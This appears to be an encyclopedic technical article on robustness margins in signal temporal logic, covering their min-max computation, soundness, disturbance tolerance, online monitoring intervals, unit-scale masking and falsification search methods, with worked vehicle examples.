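# Robustness margins in signal temporal logic as graded safety scores

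## What signal temporal logic states and why a signed margin was added

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a distance, a speed, a voltage or a protein concentration. A requirement in STL is a formula with an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a recording of those quantities satisfies it. Engineers use STL mostly for cyber-physical systems, which connect software to physical parts through sensors and actuators, such as cars, robots, aircraft power supplies and mixed analog and digital chips. The original semantics of STL returns true or false. A later quantitative semantics returns a signed number, which is positive when the recording satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The size of the number measures by how much. Most papers call this number robustness or the robustness degree.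 *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) uses the plainer word "margin" to explain what robustness measures.

### Signals, predicates and operators

A signal is a record of one or more real-valued quantities over time. For a vehicle, these might be the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the speed v in kilometres per hour. A signal from one run of a real or simulated system is called a trajectory. The theory usually treats time as continuous, but simulators and data loggers produce time-stamped samples, so monitoring tools either step from sample to sample or fill in the values between them.

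The smallest statement in STL is a predicate, which compares some function of the signal with zero at a given moment: f(x) ≥ 0. "At least 2 m from the obstacle" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0, and "at or below 50 km/h" becomes 50 − v ≥ 0. The function may mix several quantities, as in the example x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0 from Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. They call the measured quantities primary signals and the values of f secondary signals. The Boolean semantics keeps only the sign of a secondary signal. (Some papers write > where others write ≥, which matters only when f is exactly zero.)

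Operators combine predicates into formulas. The logical operators "not", "and" and "or" apply at a single moment. The temporal operators apply over an interval [a, b], measured from the moment of evaluation. If no interval is given, they apply from that moment to the end of the signal.

| Operator | A requirement that uses it | True at time t when |
|---|---|---|
| not p | The vehicle is not rolling backwards. | p is false at t |
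| p and q | The vehicle is at least 2 m from the obstacle and its speed is at most 50 km/h. | p and q are both true at t |
| p or q | The vehicle is at least 2 m from the obstacle or its speed is below 5 km/h. | at least one of p and q is true at t |
| always[a, b] p | For the next 10 seconds the battery stays below 60 °C. | p is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] p | Within 5 seconds the speed drops below 20 km/h. | p is true at some moment from t + a to t + b |
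| p until[a, b] q | The vehicle stays below 10 km/h until it is 50 m past the school gate, which happens within 60 seconds. | q is true at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and p is true from t up to t′ |

Papers often write □ or G for "always", ◇ or F for "eventually" and U for "until". The formal grammar needs only predicates, "not", "and" and "until", because the other operators can be defined from these. "Eventually p" is "true until p", where "true" is a formula that always holds, and "always p" is "not eventually not p". Definitions of "p until q" differ slightly on whether p must also hold at the first and last instants.

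Operators can nest, and most of the usefulness of the language lies there. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give a typical requirement on a circuit. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. In STL this reads

always ( |x| < 6 and ( trigger rises → eventually[0, 600] always[0, 300] |x| < 1 ) )

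where "p → q" abbreviates "not p, or q". A monitor can evaluate the formula from the inside out. It first marks the moments at which |x| < 1. From these it finds the moments that begin a quiet stretch of 300 units, which is where "always[0, 300] |x| < 1" is true, and from those the moments with such a beginning at most 600 units ahead. Each part of the formula thus gets its own true-or-false signal over time, and the verdict on the whole is the value of the outermost one at time zero.

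### Two requirements on a vehicle

Consider a vehicle that must always stay at least 2 m from an obstacle and always stay at or below 50 km/h. As an STL formula:

always (d − 2 ≥ 0) and always (50 − v ≥ 0)

The Boolean verdict is true if both predicates hold at every moment of the trajectory, and one bad instant in either makes it false.

Suppose the vehicle keeps to the speed limit in four test runs, and its closest approaches to the obstacle are 1.95 m, 0.1 m, 2.05 m and 9 m. The first two runs get the verdict "false" and the last two get "true". The first and third runs get opposite verdicts although their distances differ by only 10 cm, a gap that an ordinary distance sensor might not resolve. The verdict also doesn't distinguish the first run, a slight infringement, from the second, a near collision.

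An engineer might use an optimisation program to tune the point at which the vehicle starts to brake. Settings that bring the vehicle to within 0.1 m, 0.8 m and 1.9 m of the obstacle all return "false", so the program cannot rank them and must try settings without guidance until one returns "true". The value of d − 2 at the closest approach rises from −1.9 to −1.2 to −0.1 across these settings, so the program can use it to search for better ones.

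Donzé and Maler make the same complaint about deadlines. A required event can happen slightly late, very late or never, and a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish these cases. They think this matters more for continuous systems than for digital ones because measurements are noisy, simulations have numerical error, and the constants in both the model and the requirement are often guesses. When a system narrowly misses a requirement, a small change to the system or to an estimated threshold may be enough to meet it.

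A small disturbance can reverse a narrow pass as easily as a narrow failure. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) plots two signals that must rise above 10 within 2 time units whenever they drop below −10. Both satisfy this requirement, but the second does so only narrowly, and adding bounded random noise to it makes it fail.

The percentage of runs that satisfy a requirement does not show by how much each run passed or failed. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) simulates a small network of chemical reactions in which the number of molecules of one species settles, partly by chance, at either a low or a high level. The requirement was that the count reach at least 300 within 10 time units and then stay there for 15. About 46% of the runs satisfied it.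 A system whose count hovered around 300 and repeatedly crossed it could produce the same percentage. But the margins averaged about +170 molecules in the runs that passed and about −240 in the runs that failed, so this system was clearly splitting into two groups.

### How the margin came about

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to system design. His linear-time temporal logic describes a program's behaviour as a sequence of states. Donzé and Maler single out three features of this framework: time is an order of steps without durations, states are discrete, and a behaviour either satisfies a formula or does not. Later researchers dropped these features one by one.

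Two earlier logics, metric temporal logic (MTL) and a restricted form of it called metric interval temporal logic, attach time intervals to the operators so that a formula can express "within 5 seconds". In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković created STL by combining a bounded part of the restricted form with predicates over real numbers. They also built a prototype that turned formulas into monitors and ran these on output from Simulink, a widely used simulation program. In a later overview, they describe their aim as bringing some of the method that had worked for digital hardware to analog and mixed circuits. Analog designers relied largely on hand-written scripts that they could seldom reuse, and simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit often took hours or days.

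In 2006, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas replaced the third feature, the yes-or-no answer, with a robustness degree for finite timed sequences. Their 2009 article extends it to continuous-time signals. They worked in MTL, with basic propositions that stand for regions of the space in which the signal moves. They treated every possible signal as a point and defined the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment. A formula divides these signals into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The robustness degree of a satisfying signal is its distance from the violating set, which is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before the verdict may change. For a violating signal, it is the distance to the satisfying set, with a minus sign. Fainekos and Pappas also gave a recursive procedure that uses the parts of the formula to compute a cautious estimate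 of this distance.

Donzé and Maler credit a rival idea from systems biology to Rizk and colleagues. Biologists often have a given trace and want a formula that describes it well, so Rizk and colleagues kept the trace fixed and treated the constants in the formula as adjustable. Their score depends on how far those constants would have to change for the formula to fit the trace.

Most later work builds on the signed margin for STL that Donzé and Maler published in 2010. They observed that if true counts as +1 and false as −1, the Boolean semantics already takes the minimum for "and" and "always" and the maximum for "or" and "eventually". They changed only the predicates, so that each contributes the value of f instead of its sign. The sign of the result agrees with the Boolean verdict, a property known as soundness. They also noticed that this margin is insensitive to timing, since a signal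 that barely meets a deadline can score as high as one that meets it easily, so they added a second measure for how far events can shift in time.

Replacing distances with function values made the margin depend on how a predicate is written. In Fainekos and Pappas's definition, the margin of a basic proposition is its distance to a region under a chosen metric. In the STL version, it is the value f returns, so d − 2 ≥ 0 and 100d − 200 ≥ 0 hold for exactly the same signals but give margins that differ by a factor of a hundred. Bartocci and colleagues therefore treat the choice of f as part of the requirement, and a reader needs the predicates to judge how large a margin is.

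### What people do with margins

Model checking can prove that every possible behaviour of a moderately sized discrete system satisfies a formula. Fainekos and Pappas note that for continuous and hybrid systems (those that mix continuous motion with discrete switching) the problem is usually undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in general. In practice, validation relies heavily on testing individual runs, and the first two of the three main uses of margins are in testing.

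Monitoring means checking individual trajectories against a formula, either from a recording or while the system is running. Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), in *RTAMT*, monitored trajectories live on Toyota's Human Support Robot platform, where one requirement was that two robots always stay at least a set distance apart. Falsification is a search through a system's inputs or parameters for a trajectory that violates the formula, usually by lowering the margin until it turns negative. Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, describe falsification as a form of search-based testing. Both methods find faults, but they cover only the runs that somebody tried, so a system may still have faults when they find none.

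The third use is control or learning, where the formula or its margin helps to choose the behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues plan the acceleration of a car approaching an intersection so that it and a crossing car are never in a small box around the centre at the same time. In reinforcement learning, the margin can serve as the agent's reward.

Graded scores also interest people who want to check AI systems against formal safety specifications, because a controller that passes every test by a few centimetres deserves less confidence than one that passes by metres. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a model of the world and a safety specification, meaning a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. For autonomous driving, they suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules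 ordered by priority, each of which maps behaviours to values. A rule may be, for example, a temporal logic property, a cost function or a bound on a probability, so an STL formula with its margin would qualify.

Dalrymple and colleagues also formally define a specification as a graded score, but they score a whole policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) together with a world model, rather than a single trajectory. They insist that the score stay between 0 and 1 so that the system can satisfy its specification completely and the pressure to optimise further ends. The margin d − 2 has no upper bound, because it keeps growing as the vehicle drives away from the obstacle, so anyone using it in a specification of this kind would have to cap or rescale it first.

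## Computing the standard margin and reading what it guarantees

The min-max semantics of Donzé and Maler, which many papers call space or spatial robustness, builds the margin of a formula from the margins of its parts. Write ρ(p, t) for the margin of a formula p at time t. Seven rules cover the whole language:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not p | −ρ(p, t) |
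| p and q | the smaller of ρ(p, t) and ρ(q, t) |
| p or q | the larger of ρ(p, t) and ρ(q, t) |
| always[a, b] p | the minimum of ρ(p, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a, b] p | the maximum of ρ(p, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b |
| p until[a, b] q | the maximum, over all t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(q, t′) and the minimum of ρ(p, t″) over t″ from t up to t′ |

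The margin of "v at least c" is v − c, and the margin of "v at most c" is c − v, so the margin is positive on the permitted side of the threshold. The constant formula "true" has margin +∞. In continuous time, the minima and maxima become infima and suprema, because a signal can approach a bound without reaching it. The margin of a whole requirement is the value of its outermost operator at time zero.

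### Two trajectories by hand

Here are four samples from each of two test runs, P and Q, of the vehicle that must keep at least 2 m from an obstacle and stay within 50 km/h.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: distance d (m) | 5 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | |
| P: d − 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 | **0.8** |
| P: speed v (km/h) | 40 | 48 | 45 | 30 | |
| P: 50 − v | 10 | 2 | 5 | 20 | **2** |
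| Q: distance d (m) | 5 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 4 | |
| Q: d − 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2 | **0.7** |
| Q: speed v (km/h) | 42 | 44 | 41 | 30 | |
| Q: 50 − v | 8 | 6 | 9 | 20 | **6** |

"Always" takes the minimum along a row, so P has margins of 0.8 m and 2 km/h, and Q has margins of 0.7 m and 6 km/h. "And" takes the smaller number of each pair, which gives 0.8 for P and 0.7 for Q. Both runs satisfy the requirement, and P scores slightly higher although it came much closer to the speed limit. The "and" step compares metres with kilometres per hour as bare numbers, so changing the units can reverse the ranking.

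The margin for "eventually" is the maximum over the samples instead of the minimum. For "eventually v ≤ 35", the values of 35 − v on P are −5, −13, −10 and 5, so the margin is 5. The run passes because its last sample satisfies v ≤ 35.

"Until" takes more work. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, compute "x ≥ 0 until[4, 9] x < 10" on a signal with four unevenly spaced samples:

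| Time | x | Margin of x ≥ 0 | Margin of x < 10 | Margin of the until formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | −1 | −2 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | 12 | −∞ |
| 10 | −3 | −3 | 13 | −∞ |

At time 0, the window from 4 to 9 contains the samples at times 5 and 7, and "x < 10" could be satisfied at either one. At time 5 that predicate has margin −1, so this sample gives at most −1. At time 7 it has margin 12, and "x ≥ 0" had margins 3 and 11 at the earlier samples, so this sample gives the smallest of the three, 3. The formula's margin at time 0 is the larger of −1 and 3, which is 3.

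The exact definition of "until" can change this number. In the version that Fainekos and Pappas use, the first part need not hold at the moment of evaluation, so the 3 at time 0 drops out and the same samples give a margin of 11. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that the strict and non-strict versions of "until" can express the same requirements unless a signal switches infinitely often in a finite time. The choice therefore rarely limits what an engineer can state, but two tools can print different margins for what looks like the same formula.

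The entries at times 7 and 10 are −∞ because the window lies beyond the end of the record, and the maximum over no samples is −∞ by convention. The minimum over no samples is +∞, so a log that stops after 15 seconds gives "always[20, 30] d ≥ 2" a margin of +∞, which reflects only the missing data.

DP-TALIRO, the algorithm that Koll and colleagues adapt, fills in such a table from the last sample backwards and from the predicates up to the full formula. Its running time grows with n · m · c, where n is the number of samples, m is the number of parts in the formula, and c is the largest number of samples in any operator's window.

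### Soundness, and why zero settles nothing

The min-max margin is sound, meaning that a positive margin implies satisfaction and a negative one implies violation. This follows by induction on the formula, because the property holds for predicates and each operator preserves it.

For a predicate f(x) ≥ 0, the margin is f(x) itself, so the predicate is true if the margin is positive and false if it is negative. For "not p", a positive margin means that p has a negative one. By the induction hypothesis p is then false, so "not p" is true, and the same argument works with the signs exchanged. For "p and q", a positive minimum means that both parts have positive margins and are true, while a negative minimum means that at least one part has a negative margin and is false. The argument for "or" uses the maximum, which is positive if at least one part has a positive margin and negative if both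 have negative margins. "Always" and "eventually" extend the arguments for "and" and "or" from two parts to many moments. For "until", a positive margin means that at some moment in the window q has a positive margin and p has had one at every earlier moment, which is the condition for the formula to be true. A negative margin means that at every moment in the window either q is false or p was false earlier, so the formula is false.

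This argument does not cover a margin of exactly zero. Fainekos and Pappas prove that a satisfied formula has a margin of at least zero and a violated one a margin of at most zero, so zero is compatible with both. Suppose the vehicle is exactly 2 m from the obstacle. Then "d − 2 ≥ 0" is true with margin 0, and its negation is false with margin −0, which is also 0. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) count zero as satisfied. That gives the right answer for the predicate here but the wrong one for its negation, and the opposite convention would do the reverse.

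A formula's margin can also be zero when no single moment has margin zero. The signal e^(−t) decays towards 0 but never reaches it, so it violates "eventually x ≤ 0". The margin of x ≤ 0 is −e^(−t), which is negative at every moment, but its supremum over an infinite run is 0. A monitor that must give a verdict when the margin is zero therefore also has to evaluate the Boolean semantics.

Soundness also holds only for the signal that the monitor evaluates, which is often a set of samples. In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) show an agent whose sampled positions all avoid an obstacle, giving a positive margin, although its path between two samples passes through the obstacle. Reconstructing the signal between samples requires an assumption about its shape. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* shows that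 the reconstruction method significantly affects the computed margin and can make the difference between successful control and a crash.

Fainekos and Pappas use the size of the margin to close this gap. If the sampled margin is larger than a known limit on how far the true signal can stray from its samples, the continuous signal also satisfies the requirement, provided the samples are dense enough for the time windows in the formula. For run P, it would be enough to know that between samples the distance stays within 0.8 m of its latest reading and the speed within 2 km/h of its latest reading.

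### How large a disturbance the verdict tolerates

The size of the margin has a precise meaning under one condition, which is that every predicate function changes no faster than the signal:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all values x and y.

If the function in each predicate is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its value never changes by more than the signal does, then so is the margin of the whole formula. A disturbance that is smaller than the size of the margin at every moment therefore cannot change the verdict. For example, if a run has margin 0.8 and a disturbance never changes the signal by more than 0.7, the disturbed run has a margin of at least 0.1 and, by soundness, passes. A run with margin −0.8 would still fail under the same disturbance.

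Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove a more general version, again by induction. Suppose each predicate function changes at most L times as fast as the signal. "Not" only flips the sign, so the bound carries over. For "and", the step rests on the inequality

|min(a₁, a₂) − min(b₁, b₂)| ≤ max(|a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|),

which means that if no number in a list moves by more than some amount, the minimum doesn't either. The same is true of the maximum, and of minima and maxima over a time window. The margin of the formula therefore changes at most L times as fast as the signal, where L is the largest constant among the predicates. However deeply the operators nest, they add nothing to it.

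For run P, an error in d or v changes the corresponding margin, d − 2 or 50 − v, by the same amount. The verdict would therefore hold if every distance reading were off by less than 0.8 m and every speed reading by less than 2 km/h. The combined margin of 0.8 guarantees less, because it covers speed errors only up to 0.8 km/h. The separate margins are therefore worth keeping to show what errors a run can tolerate.

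The guarantee extends a result from one tested run to untested ones. Fainekos and Pappas show the basic case, in which all runs from nearby starting points stay within some distance of a tested run. If the tested run's margin is larger than that distance, all of them satisfy the requirement. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to pairs of systems, such as a design model and its implementation. They call two random systems conformant if, under the same input, their trajectories stay within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If every run of the model has a margin above ε, the implementation meets the requirement with at least that probability.

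This guarantee limits how much the recorded signal can change, not how strong the force causing the change can be. A weak but steady side wind, for example, can push a vehicle several metres off course. Das and colleagues instead define a system's resilience as the largest disturbance to its dynamics under which it still satisfies the formula from a given starting state. To compute a lower bound on resilience, they bound how far a disturbance of a given strength can move the trajectory, then evaluate the margin on those bounds.

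### How the wording of a predicate changes the number

The formulas "x above 3" and "2x above 6" are true of exactly the same signals, but at x = 4 the first has margin 1 and the second has margin 2. In both cases a drop of 1 in x brings the signal to the threshold, so a reader who takes the 2 as a tolerance will overestimate it by a factor of two. The second formula doesn't meet the guarantee's condition because 2x − 6 changes twice as fast as x. The theorem of Das and colleagues corrects for this by dividing the margin by L, which is 2 here, so the result is again 1.

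The same problem is harder to see in predicates that combine several quantities. In Donzé and Maler's example, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0, the function falls by 0.6 if both quantities fall by 0.2. If the size of a disturbance is measured by its largest component, L is 3, so a margin of 0.6 tolerates errors only up to 0.2.

For some functions no single constant works. An engineer might write "x is at least 10 in absolute value" as x² − 100 ≥ 0. At x = 11 the margin is 21, yet x reaches the threshold if it drops by 1. The function gets steeper as x grows, so L exists only if x stays within a known range. A function with a jump is worse. Suppose a sensor reports +1 when the vehicle is at least 2 m from the obstacle and −1 otherwise, and the predicate uses that report as f. The margin is 1 at both 2.001 m and 50 m. Soundness still holds in all these cases because it depends only on the sign of f, but the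 size of the sensor's margin doesn't bound how much the distance can change before the predicate is violated.

Functions that change too slowly do less harm, because the guarantee still holds but is weak. For example, "0.1x above 0.3" has margin 0.1 at x = 4, although x could fall by almost 1 without changing the verdict.

Fainekos and Pappas avoid the problem because they score basic propositions by distance to a region, and this distance cannot change faster than the signal. Their method requires choosing a metric and computing the distance, which is easy for an interval or a disc but harder for a region defined by a complicated formula.

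### The true distance and the recursive estimate

Even when each predicate is measured as a distance, the recursive value can differ from what Fainekos and Pappas set out to measure, the signed distance to the nearest signals with the opposite verdict. The magnitude of that distance is exactly how much the signal can be disturbed before the verdict can change.

Computing the signed distance directly requires the full set of satisfying signals, which generally has no usable description in continuous time. For a finite list of samples, Fainekos and Pappas describe a construction that goes through every pattern of true and false predicates and keeps those that make the formula true. With two predicates and 100 samples, there are 4¹⁰⁰ patterns. They therefore use the recursion in practice, and they prove that its estimate never has the wrong sign and never exceeds the signed distance in magnitude.

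The computed margin can be smaller than the true distance to violation because of how the recursion handles "or". A signal violates "p and q" if it violates p or violates q, so the violating set is the union of two sets. The distance to a union is the smaller of the two distances, which is what the recursion computes. A signal violates "p or q" only if it violates both, so the violating set is an intersection. Here the recursion takes the larger of the two distances, but the distance to the intersection can be much larger still, because the nearest point of each set may lie outside the other.

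Every number satisfies the formula "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0", so no disturbance can cause a violation, and the signed distance is +∞. The recursion instead returns the larger of x and −x, which is |x|. At x = 0.01 the margin is 0.01, which suggests that a small disturbance could cause a violation. At x = 0 the margin is 0, which isn't even enough to establish that the formula holds.

Less artificial formulas show the same effect. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two intervals cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true distance is 2, but each interval has an edge at distance 1, and the recursion returns 1. Rewriting the requirement as a single interval from −2 to 2 gives the correct value. Logically equivalent formulas can therefore have different margins even in the same units. However, moving "not" inwards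 by De Morgan's laws or distributing "and" over "or" leaves the margin unchanged.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive estimate equals the signed distance when the signal satisfies the formula, the formula uses only "and" and "always" over predicates or their negations, and the predicate margins are true distances. Runs P and Q meet these conditions. P's distance margin of 0.8 m is its true tolerance, because lowering the third reading from 2.8 m to just under 2 m produces a violation. Formulas with "or", "eventually" or "until" usually do not meet the conditions when the signal satisfies them. In the delivery task of Lindemann and colleagues, a robot must visit two regions in order within set times and avoid two others. One run cuts through a forbidden region and scores −0.15, one barely clears it and scores 0.01, and four others score 0.25. Since the task contains "eventually",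 0.25 is a lower bound on what those four runs can tolerate.

An underestimate is on the safe side for passing runs. For systems with random behaviour, Lindemann and colleagues summarise the bad end of the distribution of margins in a single risk figure. They prove that a figure based on the recursive value is never lower than one based on the true distance, provided that the risk measure never rates lower margins as less risky. For failing runs, though, the recursion can make a violation look milder than it is. The requirement "x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1" is impossible to satisfy, so its signed distance is −∞, but at x = 0 the margin is −1. A team that sorts failures by margin to decide which to repair first could therefore put a contradictory requirement near the bottom of the list.

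### Bounds on the margin of an unfinished run

A monitor on a moving vehicle has to work before the run is over. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) replaces the single margin with an interval that contains the margin of every possible continuation. A predicate gets the interval [f, f] where the signal is already known, and the interval from the lowest to the highest value f can take where it isn't. The recursion then runs on both ends. "And" takes the minimum of the lower ends and the minimum of the upper ends, while "not" negates both ends and swaps them.

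Suppose the distance in run P can only lie between 0 and 100 m, so that d − 2 lies between −2 and 98. The interval for "always d − 2 ≥ 0" over the four samples develops as follows:

| Samples seen | Known values of d − 2 | Interval for the final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | [−2, 3] |
| 2 | 3, 1.4 | [−2, 1.4] |
| 3 | 3, 1.4, 0.8 | [−2, 0.8] |
| 4 | 3, 1.4, 0.8, 2.1 | [0.8, 0.8] |

If the lower end of the interval is above zero, the run will satisfy the formula whatever happens next. If the upper end is below zero, the run has already failed. Otherwise the verdict is open. For an "always" requirement, the upper end follows the worst value so far, and the lower end is usually uninformative until the window closes, since a collision remains possible up to the last sample. For an "eventually" requirement, the lower end follows the best value so far and the upper end is usually uninformative,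 so a single value above zero can establish early that the run satisfies the requirement.

Deshmukh and colleagues monitored models from the car industry and student work in an online course, and stopped each simulation as soon as the verdict was certain. In most experiments this saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time, while the monitor itself added less than 1%.

They also state that the recursion returns exactly the range of possible margins, but for some formulas it returns a wider one. For example, take "x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0" at a future moment when x can be anything from −10 to 10. Each predicate gets the interval [−10, 10], and so does the disjunction, because the recursion treats the two mentions of x as if they could vary separately. Every actual continuation has a margin of |x|, which lies between 0 and 10. The computed interval always contains the true range, so a definite verdict is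 still correct, but a monitor may report an open verdict when no violation is possible.

More data can only narrow the interval, which limits what a live display can show. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The upper end of the interval starts at about 8, drops below zero at time 20, when the vehicle breaks the limit, and stays at −5 from time 30 onward. The vehicle slows to a permitted speed at time 35 and breaks the limit again between times 40 and 45, but the interval shows neither change because its upper end is fixed by the worst moment so far. Resetting the monitor after each violation reveals the second episode, but not the gradual recovery from the first. Zhang and colleagues instead compute, at each instant, how far the current value is from contributing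 to a violation or to satisfaction. This measure rises and falls with the speed, and the classic interval can still be derived from it.

Requirements with long time windows also keep the interval wide for most of a run. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use the ends of the interval to trigger changes of reward while an agent is learning a task. They prefer formulas with short time windows for this purpose, because a formula that spans a whole episode provides little information about the outcome until the episode is nearly over.

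## Putting different quantities on one scale

A run's combined margin is the smaller of its distance and speed margins. Run P has margins of 0.8 m and 2 km/h, and run Q has margins of 0.7 m and 6 km/h, so P ranks higher, with 0.8 against 0.7. Converting the speeds to metres per second changes the speed margins to 0.56 for P and 1.67 for Q. P's combined margin falls to 0.56 while Q's stays at 0.7, so Q now ranks higher even though both vehicles moved exactly as before.

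Both runs still pass, because changing units multiplies a margin by a positive constant, which never changes its sign. But taking the minimum of 0.8 m and 2 km/h treats one metre of clearance as equivalent to 1 km/h below the speed limit. If the speed margin is measured in metres per second, one metre is equivalent to 3.6 km/h. The order of these two runs flips when one metre counts as about 2.9 km/h, because at that rate P's 2 km/h equals Q's 0.7 m. An engineer who writes a formula with mixed units has chosen such a conversion rate, often without noticing.

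Taking the minimum also hides information. P's combined margin in km/h would stay at 0.8 if its top speed rose from 48 to 49 km/h. This effect is called masking, where one part of the formula sets the margin, so changes in the other parts do not show. When masking comes from comparing numbers in different units or ranges, it is called the scale problem.

The operator and the verdict determine which quantity masks the others. When every part of an "and" holds, the minimum margin usually comes from a quantity with small values, such as gear number. When several parts fail, the minimum is the most negative margin, which usually comes from a quantity with large values, such as engine speed. The pattern is reversed for "or".

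### How scale misleads a search for failures

Falsification tools are especially vulnerable because they use the size of the margin to choose which inputs to try next. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical set-up for a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Seven numbers set the throttle at evenly spaced times, three more set the brake, and the tool interpolates between them to get a full input signal. It simulates the car, computes the requirement's margin on the resulting trajectory, and passes it to an optimiser, which proposes ten new numbers. The loop ends when the requirement fails or after 1,000 rounds.

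The optimiser does not need the car's equations. Many tools use a randomised local search, which tries changes to the input and builds on those that lower the margin. This works only if the margin falls as the system gets closer to a violation.

Suppose a car with five gears must always keep its gear below 6 and its speed below 130 km/h. Only the speed limit can be broken, since the car has no sixth gear. The margin at each moment is the smaller of 6 − gear and 130 − speed. In any run that reaches fifth gear, the smallest gear margin is 1, so the run's margin is 1 unless the car goes faster than 129 km/h. Two such runs with top speeds of 80 and 125 km/h get the same score, so the score doesn't steer the optimiser towards the faster one.

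With an "or", the part measured in larger numbers can hide the other. Suppose a requirement says that for 30 seconds, whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must be going faster than 20 km/h. At each moment, either the engine must be at or below 4,000 rpm or the car must be above 20 km/h, so the margin is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm the engine part is 1,500, which the speed part would exceed only above 1,520 km/h. Even at 120 km/h, the speed part sets the margin only when the engine is above 3,900 rpm. If the engineer had used revolutions per hour, it would do so only above about 3,998 rpm.

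### Searching one part at a time

A method from 2019 avoids the problem by not comparing the parts. It treats the choice of which part to pursue as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. Here each part of the formula is a machine, and a play is one attempt by hill climbing to lower the margin of that part alone. Pursuing one part at a time is enough for a requirement of the form "always (p and q)", because a run that violates either part violates the whole.

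The method rewards a part according to how far hill climbing has already lowered its margin:

reward = (highest margin so far − latest margin) / highest margin so far

If attempts on the speed limit have lowered its margin from 40 to 10 km/h, the reward is 0.75. If attempts on the engine limit have lowered its margin from 2,000 to 1,900 rpm, the reward is 0.05. The units cancel, so converting either quantity to other units doesn't change its reward. The developers tried two well-known strategies for using these rewards. The simpler one usually picks the part with the best reward and occasionally picks another at random. The other, UCB1, adds a bonus to parts the search has seldom tried, and performed slightly better.

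"Always (p or q)" needs more care because it is violated only if p and q are false at the same moment. When the method tries to make p false, it takes p's margin only over the moments when q is already false, and vice versa. This assumes that the search can easily make each part false on its own. Otherwise there are few or no such moments, and the margin gives the search little or no guidance.

The developers compared the method with Breach, an established falsification tool that minimises the ordinary combined margin. Both used the same hill-climbing algorithm. The tests covered simulations of an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel control and a magnet that a neural network keeps suspended. The developers made 60 versions of varying difficulty from 11 requirements and ran each one 30 times. They made a second set of 60 by multiplying one output by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000 and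 adjusting the thresholds to match, which left the underlying task unchanged.

Breach's results depended heavily on these factors. For two versions of a requirement that limits both vehicle speed and engine speed, its successes ranged from all 30 runs to none. The bandit method with UCB1 succeeded about equally often at every scale. It also found more violations than Breach, and faster, on the set without artificial rescaling.

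Bringing the numbers to a similar size may not help, as the same requirement shows. With speed in its original units, Breach found a violation in an average of 14.1 of 30 runs. Multiplying speed by 10, which brings it closer to the range of engine speed, cut the average to 0.4. The two bandit strategies averaged 28.4 and 27.6. In this simulation the engine never reaches its limit of 4,780 rpm, so only the speed limit can be violated. Scaling up speed makes the engine margin the minimum more often, so the search more often tries to violate the engine limit, which it cannot do.

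### Formulas with many parts

The bandit method handles only formulas with two parts joined by one "and" or "or". A tree-search method from 2021 extends the idea to nested formulas. It picks a path from the whole formula down to a single predicate, computes numbers only along that path, and uses true-or-false verdicts for everything else. For example, if the formula is "p or q" and the path leads to p, the value is +∞ when q is true, because the formula then holds whatever p does, and p's margin when q is false. The sign of the result agrees with the Boolean verdict on the whole formula whichever path the method picks, so a negative value means the formula is violated.

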